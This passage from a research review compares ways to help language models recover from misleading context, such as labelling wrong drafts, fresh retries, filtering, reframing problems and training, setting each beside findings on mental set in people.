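The label helped the Nemotron and Qwen models on nearly every task, though it rarely restored their full clean accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four sets of maths problems, and it is unclear why.

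Five of the six models scored higher on MMLU with a labelled draft than with no draft. Some of this improvement comes from the label ruling out one of the multiple-choice options. That option is often a tempting one, because the researchers chose questions that good models had answered wrongly at least twice. The higher scores therefore don't show that labelling completely removes the draft's harmful effect.

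On the maths problems, the label revealed much less about the answer, but Nemotron-32B still recovered more than three quarters of its loss. This counts against the view that models simply copy, because the whole draft was still in the context. A model can apparently learn to discount text labelled as wrong, as an instruction-trained model learns to ignore much of an irrelevant statement.

Assuring Qwen3-32B that the altered competition problems meant what they said had a similarly partial effect.

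### A fresh start

A break alone doesn't help a model, because the model computes nothing between messages and its context doesn't fade. The nearest equivalent is to remove the failed attempt from the context and ask the question again.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested this on 378 short programming tasks with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model. If the first program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts. In one condition, each new attempt started from the original task alone. In the others, the model also saw its failed program, along with only a notice that it was wrong, the test output, or the test output and a request to explain the failure before rewriting.

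| Percentage of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and explanation | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

In the smallest model, fresh attempts added 18 points over the first attempt alone. Repairing the program using the test output seemed to add 12 points and used about twice as many tokens. The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when they saw the failed program with a bare notice than when they started again, a statistically significant difference. In the largest model, the four methods worked about equally well, but the explanations used 2.5 times as many tokens as fresh attempts.

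The test output gave no detectable benefit over the bare notice in any of the three models. In the chess studies, players found the better move as soon as the familiar one stopped working. These models were shown exactly how their program had failed, but often resubmitted nearly the same program. After a visible failure, 33–68% of attempts were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts.

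Repetition on this scale could account for a large loss. Suppose that a fresh attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%.

If half the attempts only repeat the last failure, the model really has about four attempts, and the chance falls to 34%.

Verma ran compressed versions of the models, but the smallest model had about the same penalty at full precision. The penalty also appeared in a second family, DeepSeek-Coder. Across six configurations, it was larger when the model's first attempts were worse, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that the penalty from seeing a failed attempt depends on how bad such attempts usually are.

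Much of this correlation arises because the penalty is averaged over all the tasks, including those the model solved on its first attempt and never retried, and better models have more of these. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 20% of the tasks on its first attempt and had a penalty of 13.8 points, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60% and had a penalty of 6.9. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that needed a retry gives about 17 points for both. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still has a smaller penalty by this measure, about 7 points, which is some evidence that better models have smaller penalties even after this adjustment.

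To check whether extra text alone lowers accuracy, Verma put two solved programs for other tasks before the question, and accuracy did not measurably change. This suggests that the harm comes from a failed attempt at the same task, not just from a longer prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the solved programs came before a first attempt rather than before eight retries.

These fresh attempts also used tests to decide when to stop, and tests aren't always available. Without them, one can take a majority vote. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each GSM-IC problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1%, even though the irrelevant sentence was still in every prompt. Accuracy on the original problems rose only from 95% to 96%, so the drop caused by the irrelevant sentence shrank from 22.6 points to 7.9. Voting works when the distractor misleads the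 model only some of the time and the wrong answers differ from one another. If the distractor usually leads the model to one particular wrong answer, voting makes that answer more certain.

### Deleted text and forgotten ideas

On the forgetting view of incubation, a break helps people when it makes the wrong answer come to mind less easily relative to the right one. If R and W are how easily the right and wrong answers come to mind, the chance of a right answer is R / (R + W). Deleting misleading text from a model's context can lower W immediately. For example, if R is 2, W is 8, and one misleading sentence accounts for 6 of the 8, deleting that sentence lowers W to 2 and raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 50%. The model has no memory of the deleted sentence, whereas a person who has forgotten a clue may still be influenced by it.

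But deletion removes only what came from the context. If all 8 come from a famous riddle in the training data, starting a new conversation leaves the chance at 20%. The failures on the altered riddles are of this kind.

Deletion is also less selective than forgetting. People remember some of their useful work after a break, while a model that starts again loses everything, including any correct steps. Deleting only the distractor can leave its effects behind, as when Qwen3.5-27B continued its earlier reasoning after researchers removed Shakespeare's plays from its context. Selective deletion also requires knowing what to delete, which is often the difficult part.

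### Cleaning up a draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to keep the useful parts of a wrong draft. In the first, the model revised the draft and solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the second, it planned a solution without seeing the draft, picked out the steps of the draft that fitted the plan, and solved the problem with only those steps.

The table gives ordinary averages of the six models' scores, in per cent. The prompts for the last three columns did not ask the model to check the draft.

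| Task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 maths | 65 | 50 | 61 | 67 |
| HMMT 2025 maths | 59 | 49 | 59 | 58 |
| GPQA science questions | 55 | 29 | 36 | 54 |
| MMLU knowledge test | 64 | 25 | 32 | 55 |
| Reasoning about code | 69 | 52 | 62 | 61 |
| Game of 24 | 78 | 43 | 63 | 78 |

Filtering recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on four of the six tasks. Revising worked well on the maths problems but much less well on the two knowledge tests, probably because the model has to read the whole draft before revising it, and the draft can mislead it.

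The averages hide some failures. On HMMT 2025, filtering brought GPT-OSS-20B only from 42% to 46%, although it scored 59% with no draft.

The first column also shows the scores a user would get by deleting the draft, which takes one run instead of two or three. Filtering rarely produced a higher average score. One exception was HMMT 2025, where Nemotron-32B scored 92% with a filtered draft and 80% with none, but the plan may explain the gain. A fair control would have the model write a plan and then solve the problem without any draft. Filtering could still be worthwhile when some drafts are right, but these tests used only wrong ones.

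More elaborate ways of managing the context produced only small gains on NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues tried three systems that refine the prompt repeatedly, keep notes from earlier problems, or organise what they have learned into a guide. These systems sometimes threw away information that the task needed. They all rely on a language model to decide what matters, so the same distractors can mislead them.

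### Restating the problem

Describing the parts of a problem differently is one of the better-supported remedies for mental set in people, as the candle and screwdriver experiments show. The best evidence that it helps models comes from trivial versions of famous puzzles, where every model did better after researchers changed the setting and kept the logic. But someone has to know the solution, or at least the trap, to rewrite a puzzle this way. It would be more useful if the model could restate the problem itself.

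*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this with a question that became popular online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They need to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six prompts. One prompt used the STAR framework from job interviews, which made the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

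| Added to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR framework | 17 of 20 |
| Role, framework and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, framework, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included the car being parked in the user's driveway, which is enough to answer the question, but the framework helped more. With the role and framework alone, the model described the task as mainly about the car in all 17 right answers and as about the person in the three wrong ones. This is similar to the effect of a separate label on Duncker's box.

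However, the framework also made the model write several steps before it answered. Jo did not include a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the improvement may have little to do with naming the task. With 17 successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The larger problem is that Jo tested one model on one question in all 120 runs, so we can't tell from the study whether the framework helps with other problems.

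After each wrong answer, Jo also asked the model how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the plain question. This follow-up almost tells the model the answer, much as the video in Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's experiment showed students the shortcut.

Moving the question within the prompt is a milder form of restating it, and its effects are inconsistent. When Cheng and colleagues put the problem at the start of the prompt and the wrong draft in the middle, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 53.6% on HMMT 2025 but fell from 81% to 55% on the code questions.

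Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, tested a wider range of methods on open-ended design tasks, such as coming up with ideas for an irrigation system. They gave five models 25 prompts for each of 81 tasks and their variants, and ran each three times. Nineteen prompts followed human creativity methods, many of which have a designer look at a problem in several ways. Four were written for AI, including some that simply asked for wild ideas beyond the obvious.

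The short requests for unusual ideas generally worked better than the elaborate methods, but the gains in novelty were moderate. Ideas from different models also remained very similar, with a strong bias toward digital technology. The closest result in people is that students took the shortcut more often after hearing "Don't be afraid to try new things".

The novelty score makes the prompts look somewhat better than they are. It measures how far an idea's meaning is from the ideas that two ordinary prompts produced, so ideas from those two prompts score low partly because they are compared with themselves. The short prompts also did well on a second measure, which has less of this bias because it compares each idea with all the model's ideas for the same task. Neither measure assesses whether an idea would work, and these tasks have no right answer for a familiar idea to block. The study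 therefore supports using encouragement to get more unusual ideas, but it is weak evidence about breaking mental set.

### Different examples

Varied practice helped people form a more general idea of how to solve the jar problems. For models, the simplest equivalent is a worked example that contains a distractor. Shi and colleagues used an example about Elsa's and Anna's apples and added that Liz has four peaches, a fact the solution doesn't use. Codex's accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 76.8%, nearly as much as with the warning. Using both gave 78.1%, hardly better than the warning alone, so the model probably learns the same thing from both.

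With the warning in place, using four worked examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary school problems from 58.8% to 66.5%, but lowered it on the longer GSM-IC problems from 76.0% to 70.6%. The drop looks a little like the effect of too much practice in people, but the four examples also differed from the single one in content.

Examples with distractors can also lower accuracy when the real question has none. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models eight worked logic problems, then a new one without distractors. In some runs, they added irrelevant facts to the examples and shuffled the statements in them, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest problems.

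| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with the altered examples than with no examples, while the two newest models in the table barely changed. Each result with examples is an average of five runs. The altered examples had both shuffled statements and irrelevant facts, so either or both could have caused the harm.

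These results don't contradict those from GSM-IC, because the questions there did contain distractors. Examples seem to help most when they resemble the question that follows. A user who doesn't know whether a question contains irrelevant text would do better with the warning, which barely hurt performance on ordinary problems.

### Training

Training changes the model itself, so it is more like years of education than an hour of practice. Yang and colleagues found that training on GSM-DC problems with many distractors made models more accurate, even on problems longer than those in training. In the Shakespeare study, though, training Olmo 3 7B on problems surrounded by irrelevant text did not reduce the loss in accuracy.

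Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same data. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce good answers. In the second, it tries problems and gets a reward for each right final answer. The third adds a reward when the model quotes or paraphrases the useful part of its context while it reasons, and another model judges whether it found the right part. The table gives simple averages of the 11 NoisyBench scores with hard negatives in the context.

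| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Supervised training | Reward for right answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Supervised training made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. The reward for finding evidence gave the best average scores, but they were only 2 or 3 points higher than with the reward for right answers alone. For Qwen3-30B, the best method improved the score by just 2.4 points.

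The paper's largest reported improvement for Qwen3-4B is based on an incorrect figure. The paper reports that, with random documents, the model's harmonic mean rose from 35.7 to 55.5, a gain of 55%. But a harmonic mean can't be higher than the ordinary average of the same scores, which is 51.0. Calculated from the individual scores, the harmonic mean is 44.7, a gain of 25%.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from resistance to distractors. Lee and colleagues say that the evidence reward helps on clean problems too, so some of the gain is probably general skill. The right measure of resistance is whether the gap between clean and distracted scores shrinks. But they found that the share of reasoning in which a distractor misled the model fell steadily during training, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is resistance.

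Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to recover from wrong drafts. They built 40,000 examples in which the model finds an error in a draft and then solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft, and 40,000 in which it confirms that a draft is right and reuses the answer. Accuracy with a wrong draft improved on all four sets of maths problems, but accuracy with a right draft fell sharply.

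If training gains g points on wrong drafts and loses l points on right ones, it helps overall only when the share of wrong drafts is above

l / (g + l).

| Maths problems | Wrong draft, before and after training | Right draft, before and after training | Share of wrong drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 73.1 → 50.6 | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 49.0 | 93% |
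| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 → 19.2 | 70.3 → 44.9 | 81% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 → 27.8 | 76.8 → 49.1 | 81% |

Without a draft, the untrained model solves 40% to 59% of these problems correctly. If its drafts were correct that often, the training would do more harm than good on all four sets, though only barely on AIME 2024. The sets have only 10 to 21 problems each, so the thresholds are rough, but the losses on correct drafts are large and consistent. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy with incorrect drafts by just 2 to 5 points.

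The model's accuracy with a correct draft fell to about its level without a draft. It seems to have learned to solve problems from scratch more often, even when the draft was worth using. A person who distrusted every familiar method would have the same problem, because a mental set usually saves effort.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Some remedies for models have no human counterpart because they act directly on the numbers inside the model. Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers to those in one or more layers to push the model towards a particular behaviour. Gupta, Liu and Zou used steering in CogLoadBench to counter the effect of extra material in the context, but F1 scores rose by an average of only 0.42 points out of 100, while extra documents had lowered some scores by more than 20 points. Switching off attention heads has a larger effect, but it also lowers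 clean accuracy.

### The interventions compared

The last column rates the evidence for the effect in models.

| Intervention | Effect in people | Effect in models | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn or encourage | More than half of warned people found the short method | A warning recovered about a quarter of the loss in GSM-IC; labels on wrong drafts helped most models and hurt one on maths | Moderate: several studies, but results vary by model |
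| Make the old method fail | All 23 chess players who had missed the better win found it | Models found rarer solutions when the facts ruled out the others, but test output did not improve their repairs | Moderate, mostly from small or open-weight models |
| Take a break or start again | Average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations | Fresh attempts beat repair with a bare notice by 6–7 points in two small code models and roughly tied in a larger one | Good for small code models, weak for the strongest models |
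| Clean up the context | No direct equivalent | Filtering wrong drafts recovered nearly all the loss on four of six tasks | Moderate, but deleting the draft works about as well |
| Describe the problem differently | Empty boxes roughly doubled success on the candle problem | Rewording famous puzzles helped every model; a framework raised success on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% | Good for rewording by a person, weak for the framework |
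| Show the better method | 71% adopted the shortcut, against 9% of the control group | A leading question corrected 19 of 20 wrong answers | Weak: one question, and it nearly gives the answer away |
| Vary the practice | People formed a more general idea of the solution | Examples with distractors added 4 points in GSM-IC but did harm on clean logic problems | Moderate; the effect depends on the question |
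| Remove time pressure | People in a hurry showed stronger sets | Longer reasoning helps on some problems and harms on others | Conflicting |
| Change the reward | Money for speed slowed people down when the boxes were full | Training with rewards for answers and evidence raised hard-negative averages by 2–16 points | Limited: one study, and part of the gain may be general skill |
| Train a fallback | No direct equivalent | Helped with wrong drafts, but cost 22–28 points with right ones | Limited: one model and small test sets |
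| Steer internal activity | None | Average gain of 0.42 F1 points | Limited: one study with almost no effect |
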